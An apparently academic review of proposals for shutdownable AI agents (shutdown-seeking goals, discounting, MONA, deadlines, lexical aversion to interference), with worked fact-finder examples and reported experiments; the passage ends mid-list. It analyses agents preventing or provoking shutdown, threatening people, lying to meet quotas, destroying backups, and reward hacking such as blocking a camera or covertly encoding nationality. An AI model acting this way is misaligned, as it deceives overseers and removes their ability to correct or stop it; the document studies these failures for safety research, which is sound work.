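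The tripwire detects only abilities that help the agent reach the button. It would not detect expertise in stock fraud, for example, because that would not help the agent open the safe.

Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is a safer goal than most because the agent can't keep working on it after achieving it. Consider an agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it may be 99.999 percent sure that it has succeeded, but it can always use more resources to become a little surer. An agent that has shut down can't do this. An agent that wants to shut down also can't easily be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it knows that it hasn't. Any extreme precautions would have to come before it tries to shut down.

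### Rewards that are negative everywhere else

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give an earlier formal version in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but can't be run because its own choices are not computable. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which means making no more observations and taking no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes total reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward.

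Whether the agent seeks or avoids this state depends on the sign of its other rewards. If an agent knows its environment and has an action that is certain to end its life, that action is worth zero. When its other rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent stays alive. When all its other rewards are negative, every action that keeps it alive is worth less than zero, so it chooses to die. Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to turn the first agent into the second. Adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference because every course of action gets the same addition, but here only those that keep the agent alive get it.

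The fact-finding case works the same way. Suppose the agent gets one unit of reward per fact but incurs a fixed penalty if it is still running after the point when someone might press the button. Its expected reward is the number of facts it finds now, plus the probability of no press times (100 − the penalty).

| Charge for running on | Leave | Prevent | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 50 | Prevent |
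| 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 | Leave |
| 200 | 0 | −50 | 30 | Cause |

The agent chooses Cause at any charge above 125. It then finds 50 facts on average, half as many as it would have found if it had left the button alone.

A fixed penalty for staying on can be too small when the agent has more to gain. If 1,000 facts are still to come and the penalty is 200, staying on is worth 800, so the agent again tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. The theorem requires every reward to be negative, so the penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain in a step. Developers can cap the rewards they give in training, but they can't directly control what the trained agent comes to value.

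Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. Unlike other tripwires, it doesn't require anyone to specify a forbidden condition. They call the proposal tentative. They warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to end its own life is a significant design challenge.

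They also show that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, whether or not it is, because it never observes its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that every step carries a 0.1 chance of death and that no step carries any. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 0.11. But it can still believe that actions it has never tried would be fatal. An agent that wants to shut down would therefore come to doubt the methods it had tried and turn to unfamiliar ones, which its designers are less likely to have made safe.

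### A quota for the fact-finder

The overseers can also adopt a rule that they press the button only after the agent has reported 150 facts. If the agent leaves the button alone, it finds 50 facts now and 100 at the next step, and the overseers then press the button. If it interferes, it has only 140 facts by then and needs another step. As long as the overseers keep to the rule, trying to cause a press only delays the agent's shutdown, so it chooses Leave and its users get all 150 facts. If the overseers have to press early, the agent will not resist.

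But the overseers may not keep to the rule. Suppose the agent wants to run for as few further steps as possible, and that Cause has a chance *q* of getting the button pressed early. Honest work takes one more step. Cause takes none if it succeeds and two if it fails, an average of 2(1 − *q*), so the agent chooses Cause whenever *q* is above one half. In the original case *q* is 0.9. The overseers could deter the agent by making it run for 11 more steps after a failed attempt, because Cause would then take 1.1 steps on average, more than honest work. But they would have to keep an agent running just after it misbehaved, when the shutdown button is meant to let them turn it off.

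The agent can also lie. After the first step it could report 150 facts when it has found only 50. If nobody checks, it shuts down a step early. If the overseers reject the report, it can still find the other 100 facts at the next step, so it loses nothing by trying. It will therefore lie however small its chance of success, unless a rejected report delays shutdown further. Checking every fact before pressing the button prevents this, at least for facts that are easy to check. The agent may still fill its quota with trivial facts, and it has no reason to look for more than 150.

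So the agent's usefulness is limited by how well its overseers can describe a task and verify the result. Goldstein and Robinson recommend shutdown as a goal partly because it is much easier to define than human flourishing, and the same goal works for any number of tasks. This is true of the final goal, but overseers face much of the same difficulty when they define the conditions for pressing the button. A large quota also gives the agent the usual reasons to acquire resources, since more computing power would let it meet the quota and be shut down sooner.

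### Provoking a press

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two complaints, that the manipulation might harm people and that it might work so often that nobody gets any use out of the agent. They regard both as signs of a badly designed environment, and think developers can recover from the failure. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures until someone turns it off, the developers can build a new version that gains nothing by doing this. They say that to make the objection decisive, a critic would have to show that no suitable environment is possible.

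This is a good reply when the provocation is disturbing pictures, but it is much weaker when the first provocation does serious harm. The agent has a reason to cause serious harm, because people are quickest to shut down a system that is doing great damage. The incentive to provoke people also grows with the difficulty of the task, since an agent that needs years of honest research to earn its shutdown would gain far more from a provocation than one that needs an afternoon.

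Threats work unusually well for an agent that wants to be shut down. An agent that threatens people to get money for paperclips risks being shut down, but a shutdown-seeking agent demands exactly that. People who give in can at least be sure that the agent will do nothing further. But if they always give in, making a threat becomes the agent's fastest way to get out of any task. If they refuse, the agent has a reason to carry out the threat.

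Goldstein and Robinson propose a better answer, which they call slow shutdown. The operators cut the agent's computing power until it is nearly off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating anyone or to hasten its full shutdown. This takes away its means of doing harm without giving it the shutdown it wants. It works only if the operators can cut the power before the agent can act, and if the agent doesn't count being nearly off as being shut down.

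Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Once developers have tested their methods on these agents, they could build and deploy agents with other final goals. They concede that the deployed agents would then have no tripwire. Developers would also probably have to train the new agents from scratch, because a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal. An agent that wants paperclips again has a reason to keep its button from being pressed, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

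### Restarts and copies

An agent can want to be shut down temporarily or permanently. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent that wants temporary shutdown might first set up defenses so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They think an agent that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. But it has a reason to get rid of anything that might restart it, including backups, spare hardware and the people who know how to use them.

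They consider a related case, in which the agent disempowers humanity before shutting down because it fears that a failed attempt would be its last. They reply that people might block such a plan, so the agent would do better to shut down directly. They add that people who noticed the plan could let the agent shut down. This second reply undermines the first, because if people respond to sabotage by shutting the agent down, the agent loses very little by attempting it.

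For example, suppose that after an ordinary shutdown there is a 0.2 chance that someone restarts the agent. The agent could first try to destroy its backups, which has a 0.9 chance of working and would make a restart impossible. If the attempt fails, the operators press the button at once, and the chance of a restart is still 0.2. Shutting down directly gives the agent a 0.8 chance of staying off, while trying sabotage first gives it a 0.98 chance. To deter the sabotage, the operators would have to respond with something the agent likes less than shutdown.

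The meaning of "off" also becomes unclear when an agent can run as many copies. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as a fall in the agent's computing use below some threshold, which is clear enough for a robot with a single processor. But they acknowledge that an agent that identified with all its copies, or with similar systems, might try to destroy a great deal to make sure they had all stopped. A language model that aimed only to end the current session would avoid this danger, because other running sessions wouldn't matter to it. But the tripwire would then end only that session, and the same model could start the next one with the same dangerous abilities. Disabling the system more completely would require a broader shutdown goal, which would give the agent more to attack.

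### Successors without the goal

An agent working toward a quota may build helpers. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones because it faces the same risk as human developers, that a helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly. Since a shutdown goal is a general way to make an agent safe, they expect the helpers to be shutdown-seeking too.

However, human developers have to live with the results, while this agent plans to be shut down. Suppose the fact-finder could start a helper that delivered the missing 100 facts immediately and then went on collecting facts forever. The fact-finder would get its press a step early. After that, it would have no reason to care what the helper did, unless the helper might switch it back on. Helpers that don't want to shut down will also outlast those that do, so a system that produces both kinds will end up with mostly helpers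 that keep running.

### Usefulness falls as capability rises

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes the agent that Martin and colleagues studied as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of performing tasks. Obstacles to shutdown can delay this, but each one has to be harder to overcome than the task is to finish, and fewer obstacles are hard enough as the agent becomes more capable. Goldstein and Robinson say that if an agent shuts down immediately, we should be relieved that this was its only goal and improve the environment. That is sensible advice for a laboratory, but a company selling the agent's work might switch to a different goal instead, a temptation that Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge.

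They also consider whether the proposal encourages the agent to develop the abilities people fear, since those abilities would help it open the safe that holds its shutdown button. They doubt that other agents would have less reason to develop them, because hacking is useful for most goals, and argue that a shutdown-seeking agent would at least use them only to shut itself down. The second point holds for an agent that can reach its button directly, but an agent that can hack a hospital and not the safe could threaten the hospital to make people shut it down.

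### What training would teach

Goldstein and Robinson propose putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward each time it presses the button. They think this would be considerably easier than training an agent to have a precisely weighted utility function. The behavior probably is easier to train, but the agent may not learn the goal of being shut down, because several goals fit the same behavior.

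They name two of these themselves. The agent might come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. Or it might want to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to make sure someone kept turning it back on. They suggest the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy for the first problem. No particular button brings a reward under that scheme, so the agent is less likely to become attached to one. But the training would favor anything that ended the run quickly, including crashing the simulation.

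A third possibility is that the agent comes to value the work. Under the quota rule, finished tasks always come just before a press, so training gives the agent as much reason to value finding facts as to value shutting down. It could easily come to value both. If it values a press as much as 200 facts, it behaves like the agent with a charge of 200: it tries to cause a press when fewer than 175 facts remain and to prevent one when more than 225 remain. As with a fixed correction, tests on short tasks alone would not reveal the attempts to prevent a press.

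Ordinary training pushes agents toward valuing their own continuation. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for reaching an objective in an open-ended game will probably avoid actions that end the game, because it can get no reward afterward. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, the three most capable models kept working past a shutdown notice in 88 to 95 percent of runs when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. Those models may only have been trying to finish their task. But a shutdown-seeking agent must not value finishing tasks for its own sake either, and developers who want a capable agent will train it on many tasks. A general-purpose model might also learn to look for the shutdown button only in the environments where pressing it was rewarded.

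Even an agent with the right goal might not behave well in a new setting. Gunter and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for agents that come close to maximizing a known reward. If all such agents shut down within a certain average time in one environment, then slightly better maximizers take at most one step longer in a sufficiently similar environment. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. Slow shutdown and temporary shutdown are close to being examples. The guarantee also assumes that the agent pursues the known reward, so it doesn't help if training has made it pursue a proxy instead.

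No experiment has yet settled which goal an agent would learn. Cullen and colleagues list three proposals for shutdownable agents that had experimental support by April 2026, and shutdown-seeking isn't among them. A useful test would train an agent to earn its shutdown and then distinguish between the goals that training had rewarded together. Once the rewards had stopped, the test could let the agent choose among a button that does nothing, an unmarked switch that turns it off, and more of the work it used to do.

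## Impatient and time-limited agents

Shutdown takes away an agent's future, so an agent that cares little about its future has little reason to prevent it. This escape gives up Patience, which only the Third Theorem assumes.

An agent can be made impatient or time-limited in three ways. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Myopic optimization trains each action only on the reward from its own step or episode. An agent with a deadline gives full weight to what happens before a set time and no positive weight to anything after it.

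### Discounting

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent with γ = 1 is perfectly patient and ranks two lives equally if they contain the same rewards in a different order. Thornley suggests training impatient agents by giving a higher reward for facts found early than for facts found late.

In the fact-finding case, Leave is then worth 50 + 50γ and Prevent is worth 40 + 90γ, so the agent prevents the press once γ exceeds 0.25. But Thornley's minimally useful agent gives up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step, which requires a γ of about 0.5.

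| Discount factor | Leave | Prevent | Choice | Gives up 50 facts now for 101 later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 49 | Leave | No |
| 0.2 | 60 | 58 | Leave | No |
| 0.3 | 65 | 67 | Prevent | No |
| 0.5 | 75 | 85 | Prevent | Yes |
| 0.9 | 95 | 121 | Prevent | Yes |

No value of γ makes the agent pursue the useful project without also interfering. Both options give up something now for more later, but interfering has the higher return. Prevent gives up 10 facts now for an average of 40 later, or four for one, while the project returns only about two for one. An agent patient enough for the project is therefore also patient enough to interfere, and when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent interferes but doesn't pursue the project.

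Discounting therefore works only if interference gives the agent a lower discounted return than the work people want done. At γ = 0.5, preventing the press would have to use up more than 20 facts before the agent declined, and at γ = 0.9 more than 36. Thornley calls impatience a promising avenue, but says the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. More capable agents will tend to have to give up less. If prevention uses up 5 facts instead of 10, the value of γ above which the agent prevents the press falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

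Higher stakes lower the threshold too. With 1,000 facts still to come, the agent prevents the press at any γ above 0.025.

A discounting agent may also behave well until a large reward is near. Suppose γ is 0.2 and an archive with 10,000 facts will open in five steps. Preventing a press still uses up 10 facts and makes the agent 0.4 more likely to be running when the archive opens. Five steps before the opening, that added chance is worth 1.28 facts to the agent, so it leaves the button alone. Three steps before, the added chance is worth 32 facts, so the agent prevents the press.

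### When interference is free

Even extreme impatience doesn't stop an agent from interfering if interference uses up nothing. At γ = 0.01, with every action yielding 50 facts now, Leave is worth 50.5 and Prevent 50.9, so the agent chooses Prevent. The First Theorem requires only a preference for staying on, however slight, and this agent has one.

Discounting doesn't make such preferences rarer either. Suppose the agent in the Second Theorem's six short and six long lives finds its facts at the first step in the short lives and at the second step in the long ones. With γ = 0.5, a long life with 4 facts is worth as much as a short life with 2. The agent is indifferent in only three of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life, compared with six when it doesn't discount. It prefers the short life in 24 pairs and the long life in nine.

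The preference disappears only at γ = 0. The agent is then indifferent among all lives that start the same way, however good or bad their later outcomes. It may also interfere at random when doing so doesn't reduce its current reward, and it still has a reason to resist any press that would take effect before it collects that reward.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

An agent that optimizes one step at a time can still be useful if somebody else looks ahead for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with

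immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. To train a neural network this way, developers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply a standard algorithm.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to stop reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They are concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to collect more reward later. Preventing a press has the same structure. In the fact-finding case, the agent's choice depends on how the overseer scores the two actions:

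| Training signal | Leave | Prevent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts that follow (ordinary training) | 100 | 130 | Prevent |
| This step's facts only, with no approval | 50 | 40 | Leave |
| Approval from an overseer who recognizes interference and gives it no credit | 100 | 40 | Leave |
| Approval from an overseer who doesn't notice the interference | 100 | 90 | Leave |
| Approval based on what actually happens | 100 | 130 | Prevent |

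In the fourth row, an overseer who doesn't realize that an action blocks the button sees an agent that found 10 fewer facts for no apparent reason, and scores it lower. So the overseer doesn't need to detect interference to discourage it. The agent still takes on useful long-term projects. An overseer who expects 101 facts from a project scores starting it above finding 50 facts now, so the agent starts it. The agent is impatient about its own reward, but it acts patiently when the overseer can see the benefit of waiting. This weakens the Third Theorem's trade-off between patience and shutdownability, because long-term projects no longer require the agent itself to value later reward.

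The last row shows how this protection can fail. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the true value of acting optimally from then on. They offer this as reassurance about performance, but in the fact-finding case the optimal agent prevents the press. The protection depends on the overseer either not foreseeing the benefit of interference or refusing to reward it.

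### What happened when they trained agents this way

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same step-by-step rewards. In two of the environments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

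In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never penalized the model. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

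The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to a shutdown test. An agent on a four-by-four board gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, the run continues and it can score twice. Blocking takes extra steps, each of which lowers the reward by 0.01, so the agent gives up a little reward to prevent the run from ending, as the fact-finder does when it chooses Prevent. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, but a one-step agent with good approval didn't.

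Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents in this environment, and adds some small experiments with other kinds of approval:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
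| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The contrast between the first two rows is striking, but the exact approval came from a policy already known to do the task properly, which a real overseer doesn't have. In the third row, a trained classifier replaced that policy, and the agent mostly failed to do anything. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. That seems right, but it also means we can learn little from the zero in the third row, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole hasn't had much chance to learn to score with two.

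In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried approval based on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, which made the decision, and scored the summary by the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality, although it was still optimizing one step at a time. Developers will be tempted to use this kind of approval because observing an outcome is usually easier than predicting it.

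None of these agents had a shutdown button, so the evidence concerns a similar incentive in small environments. The approach also does not address interference within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps much too small for an agent to do unacceptable damage in one. If developers treat a whole afternoon's work as one step, the agent has a reason to prevent its button from being pressed all afternoon. It also has a reason at every step to mislead whoever gives the approval.

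### Goals that expire

An agent with a deadline can be patient until the deadline arrives. Dalrymple's time-bounded utility, which Cullen and colleagues list among the proposals for shutdownable agents, is designed to make an agent prefer being off after a certain time. The agent earns utility for what it achieves by the deadline, and if it stays on afterward, it loses more than it could have earned. If the fact-finder can earn at most 150 by the deadline and loses 200 for running past it, its best plan always includes shutting down on time, provided it has a sure way to do so.

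Developers would have to show the agent a clock during training, because the value of the same situation changes as the deadline approaches. They would compute values backward from the deadline, after which the agent can earn no more reward. The agent has no reason to slow its clock, since it would then run late and be penalized.

But an agent with a deadline can still have reason to prevent an earlier shutdown. If the deadline comes after the second step, Prevent still yields 130 facts on average and Leave yields 100, so the agent prevents an early press. This incentive weakens as the deadline approaches. Suppose an agent finds 10 facts per step for 20 steps and can block its button by giving up 30 facts. At the start, it does so if the chance of an immediate press is above 0.15. With five steps left, the chance must be above 0.6, and with three left, blocking is never worthwhile.

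Operators could instead set the deadline after the first step and renew the agent if they were satisfied. The fact-finder would compare 50 facts with 40 and leave the button alone, and if the operators renewed it, it would find the other 100 facts in its second term. This works well for jobs that divide into separately rewarded pieces. It fails for the project that yields nothing now and 101 facts later, unless somebody rewards the first half before any facts arrive, and that reward would again be the overseer's approval.

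An agent with a short deadline may still be able to do a lot of harm in an hour, and it is indifferent to damage that appears later. In the private database example, breaking in yields 52 facts now instead of 50 but raises the chance of a press to 0.99. A plain maximizer stays out because a press would prevent it from collecting facts later. An agent whose goal expires after the first step breaks in, and so does a discounting agent with γ below about 0.04.

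A time-limited agent will also trade away what happens after its deadline for a small gain before it. If somebody offers it 20 facts now in return for permanent access to its operators' accounts, it accepts, because nothing that happens to the accounts after the deadline matters to it. For the same reason, it has no reason to make sure that a helper it has built shuts down on time.

A penalty only slightly larger than the possible earnings is safer than a huge one. If the agent thinks its shutdown has a 1 percent chance of failing, it would give up as many as 2 facts to remove that risk under a penalty of 200, and as many as 100 under a penalty of 10,000. With the larger penalty, the agent might start interfering with other things to make sure it stays off.

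Cullen and colleagues say that many proposals for shutdownable agents are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents. They name a few that have experimental support, but these do not include time-bounded utility or shutdown-seeking.

### Long plans and longer goals

Myopic training removes one source of long-term planning, but an agent can learn to plan from other sources. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An agent that has learned from human examples of long projects may carry out such a project even if it was never rewarded for the result. If the examples include people protecting their projects from interruption, the agent may learn to do that too.

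An agent can also carry out a long plan by accident, because each step happens to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent does better by luck, and it could also happen to take the first step of a plan that ends in interference. They consider this much less dangerous than searching for such plans, which is fair, since plans that require giving something up at each step will seldom arise by accident.

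A more serious possibility is that the trained agent cares about the future even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not guarantee against this. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would create, but a model may still pursue goals of its own if developers gave it a character by other means.

Training one episode at a time makes it especially hard to tell whether an agent cares about anything beyond the current episode. If nothing carries over between episodes, an agent that wants as many facts as possible in this episode behaves the same as one that wants as many as possible ever, so reward can't favor either. They behave differently in deployment, where files and accounts persist, because only the second has a reason to give up facts today to keep running tomorrow.

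Developers could separate the two by letting something carry over between training episodes. For example, the agent might be able to give up 10 facts in this episode to gain 40 in the next. Rewarding the agent in each episode only for that episode's facts would train it not to make that trade. But it would also train the agent not to leave good notes for its next session, and users of a long-running assistant would want those notes.

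### Would capable agents be patient anyway?

Agents already complete tasks that call for a lot of foresight. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The length of task it completes 80 percent of the time is about 70 minutes. The newest models may do better, since METR's page for these measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, can lag behind new releases or leave them out. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

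Steep discounting is poorly suited to training on long tasks that are rewarded only at the end. If a task takes 100 actions, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 per action initially values the final reward at less than one part in 10³⁰ of its full value, so almost any immediate reward would distract it. Developers who reward only finished work therefore need discount factors close to 1, far above the threshold for interference.

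But being able to do long tasks is different from caring about the distant future. A chess program can sacrifice a piece for an advantage many moves later without valuing the next game at all. METR's horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, and doesn't measure how much a model would give up to be running next week. A model could do well on these tasks because training made it value late rewards, because it imitates people who do, or because an overseer approved each step.

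Psychologists measure how much people care about the future more directly, by offering them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this method to a language model, on the grounds that it separates preference from planning and effort. An option's value is the size of its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay.

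Such a weight may not exist in a usable form. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models choices of this kind with sums of about $25, $55 and $85. Most models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't follow the expected pattern of waiting less often when the delay was longer and more often when the premium was larger. Developers couldn't infer a discount factor from such answers, let alone confirm that it was below 0.25. Even answers that fit the pattern would be weak evidence about shutdown, because the model never receives the money.

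Capable agents will probably be patient within a task, because developers want them to be, but they have no comparable need to care about what happens afterward. A limited horizon is therefore a more plausible protection when operators press the button between tasks than during one, and longer tasks leave more time in which the button might be pressed mid-task. Thornley's neutral agents avoid this difficulty in principle, since they can be patient within a life of any given length.

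MONA could protect against a press in the middle of a task, but developers would have to stop rewarding results. Farquhar and colleagues expect that to lower performance, since an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that nobody understands. In 2025 they advised against using the method on existing systems, whose failures people could still notice and correct. They thought it might become necessary once agents actively resisted correction.

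## Aversion to interference and absolute priority for shutdown

An agent that wants to keep running may still leave its shutdown button alone because it dislikes interfering with it. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because when two lives match in every other respect, it prefers the one in which it didn't try to interfere. Nothing else about the agent has to change, so it can still be patient, have complete preferences and care about its future as much as its users want.

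Suppose the fact-finder loses a fixed number of points whenever it chooses Prevent or Cause. Without the penalty, Prevent is worth 130 facts and Leave 100, so any penalty above 30 makes it choose Leave. But the required penalty grows with the number of facts still to come, F. Prevent raises the chance of running on by 0.4 and gives up 10 facts, so the penalty must exceed 0.4F − 10.

| Facts still to come | Leave | Prevent, before the penalty | The penalty must exceed |
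|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 940 | 390 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 9,040 | 3,990 |

A penalty is easier to set than a correcting term because it only has to be large enough, not exact. The agent loses points for Cause as well as for Prevent, so a penalty that is far too large doesn't make it seek shutdown. But to make the penalty large enough, developers need to know the highest stakes the agent will ever face. The original case requires a penalty of 30, but even a penalty of 100 fails once more than 275 facts are still to come.

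### Too narrow or too weak

Thornley considers how developers might train such an aversion. They put the agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough episodes it reliably lets the person through. But it may have learned only to keep out of people's way, so its behavior doesn't show that it is averse to interfering.

If developers train an agent against each method of interference they think of, the agent may learn a separate aversion to each of those methods and none to the rest. Thornley thinks this is a real possibility because no simple formula defines which actions count as interference. He adds that a patient agent would give up a lot to find a method that its aversions don't cover.

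The aversion may also be too weak. It could outweigh everything the agent stood to gain in training but not a larger gain available in deployment. Nobody can yet measure the strength of such an aversion by inspecting the network.

These two doubts call for different remedies. Suppose training gave the fact-finder a penalty of 1,000 for blocking the button but none for talking its operator out of pressing it. If talking works as well as blocking and also uses up 10 facts, Leave is worth 100 to the agent, blocking is worth −870 and talking is worth 130, so the agent talks. Raising the penalty for blocking to a million would not change that choice.

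In his later paper, Thornley calls a reliable aversion to interference the second line of defense, after training agents to do what we want and before his own proposal. He thinks it is a good goal for training, but that developers may well fail to achieve it. They might reward the wrong behavior, or the agent might learn the wrong lesson even when they reward the right behavior. They can't check which lesson the agent has learned, and the agent might start working against them partway through training.

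### Making the aversion absolute

One way to make sure the aversion is strong enough is to let nothing outweigh it. One consideration has lexical priority over another if the agent compares its options on the first and uses the second only to break ties. An agent that gives lexical priority to not interfering rules out Prevent and Cause before it counts any facts. It chooses Leave whether 100 facts are still to come or 10 billion, so its developers don't have to guess how much is at stake.

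But lexical priority doesn't change which actions count as interference. An agent that avoids blocking the shutdown button but permits itself persuasion will still talk its operator out of pressing it, even if it ranks not blocking above everything else. Lexical priority also makes the opposite error more serious. If an agent wrongly classes a harmless progress report as interference, it will still send the report under a finite penalty of 40 when enough depends on it, but never under an absolute ban.

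Thornley's theorems do not assume continuity, so an agent does not escape them merely because its lexical priorities violate continuity. An agent that puts medical facts lexically above all others can still satisfy all six conditions of the First Theorem. If running on offers it any chance of one more medical fact, it will prefer to stay on and will prevent a press, even at the loss of any number of other facts. An agent that gives lexical priority to being off also violates continuity, and it will reliably choose Cause. A finite penalty for interfering is enough to violate the sixth condition, and giving the aversion lexical priority makes it hold at any stakes.

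### Benavoli and colleagues' two layers

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the fullest case for lexical priority. A scale is Archimedean if enough copies of any small amount add up to more than any large amount. A lexical ranking is not Archimedean, unlike a score in facts.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a human instructs the agent either to shut down or to stay on. The agent then chooses whether to be on or off and which plan to carry out. They want the agent always to follow this instruction. They also want its preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, because an emergency stop should mean the same thing whatever the agent is working on.

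Independence implies that the agent's utility is the sum of two terms, one for being on or off and one for the task. They prove that the agent can then obey in every case only if the first term depends on the instruction. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for following the instruction, and the bonus has to be larger than anything it could gain on the task by disobeying.

A fixed bonus for obedience fails when the number of tasks is unknown. If disobeying once lets the agent finish *k* further tasks worth 100 facts each, the bonus must exceed 100*k*, and *k* can't be bounded in advance. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 50 equals infinity plus 150, so an obedient agent would have no reason to find more facts. Benavoli and colleagues therefore score obedience and task performance separately, as a pair of numbers. The agent compares plans on obedience first, and on the task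 only when obedience is equal.

The construction works as intended, but the paper's title overstates the result. The paper itself shows that a finite bonus is enough whenever the value of the tasks has a known limit. For example, if the fact-finder could never have more than 10,000 facts still to come, a penalty of 4,000 would be enough. Safety requires a non-Archimedean scale only if the stakes have no limit that developers are willing to rely on.

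The larger gap concerns the second requirement. The human's instruction is fixed before the agent moves, so the model has no action that changes what the human wants. In the fact-finding case, the agent could carry out Prevent in two ways. If it jams the button, its operators will sometimes want it off and be unable to turn it off, which the top layer rules out. But if it hides an alarming result so that they never want it off, it obeys every instruction it receives. Prevent then ties with the other action on the top layer, and the agent chooses Prevent because 130 is more than 100. To stop this, developers would have to put honesty or non-manipulation on the top layer too, and both are much harder to define than obedience.

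Benavoli and colleagues also explain why an agent might not learn these layers from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out what the human had said beforehand, the agent learns to prefer whichever state, on or off, was more common in the data. They suggest building in the top layer and having the agent learn only the task layer, but they leave open how to do this.

### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

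A design with more layers fills some of these gaps. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in how likely the off-switch is to work.
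3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. **The task.** It earns the ordinary task reward, which can never exceed a fixed limit *B* in either direction.

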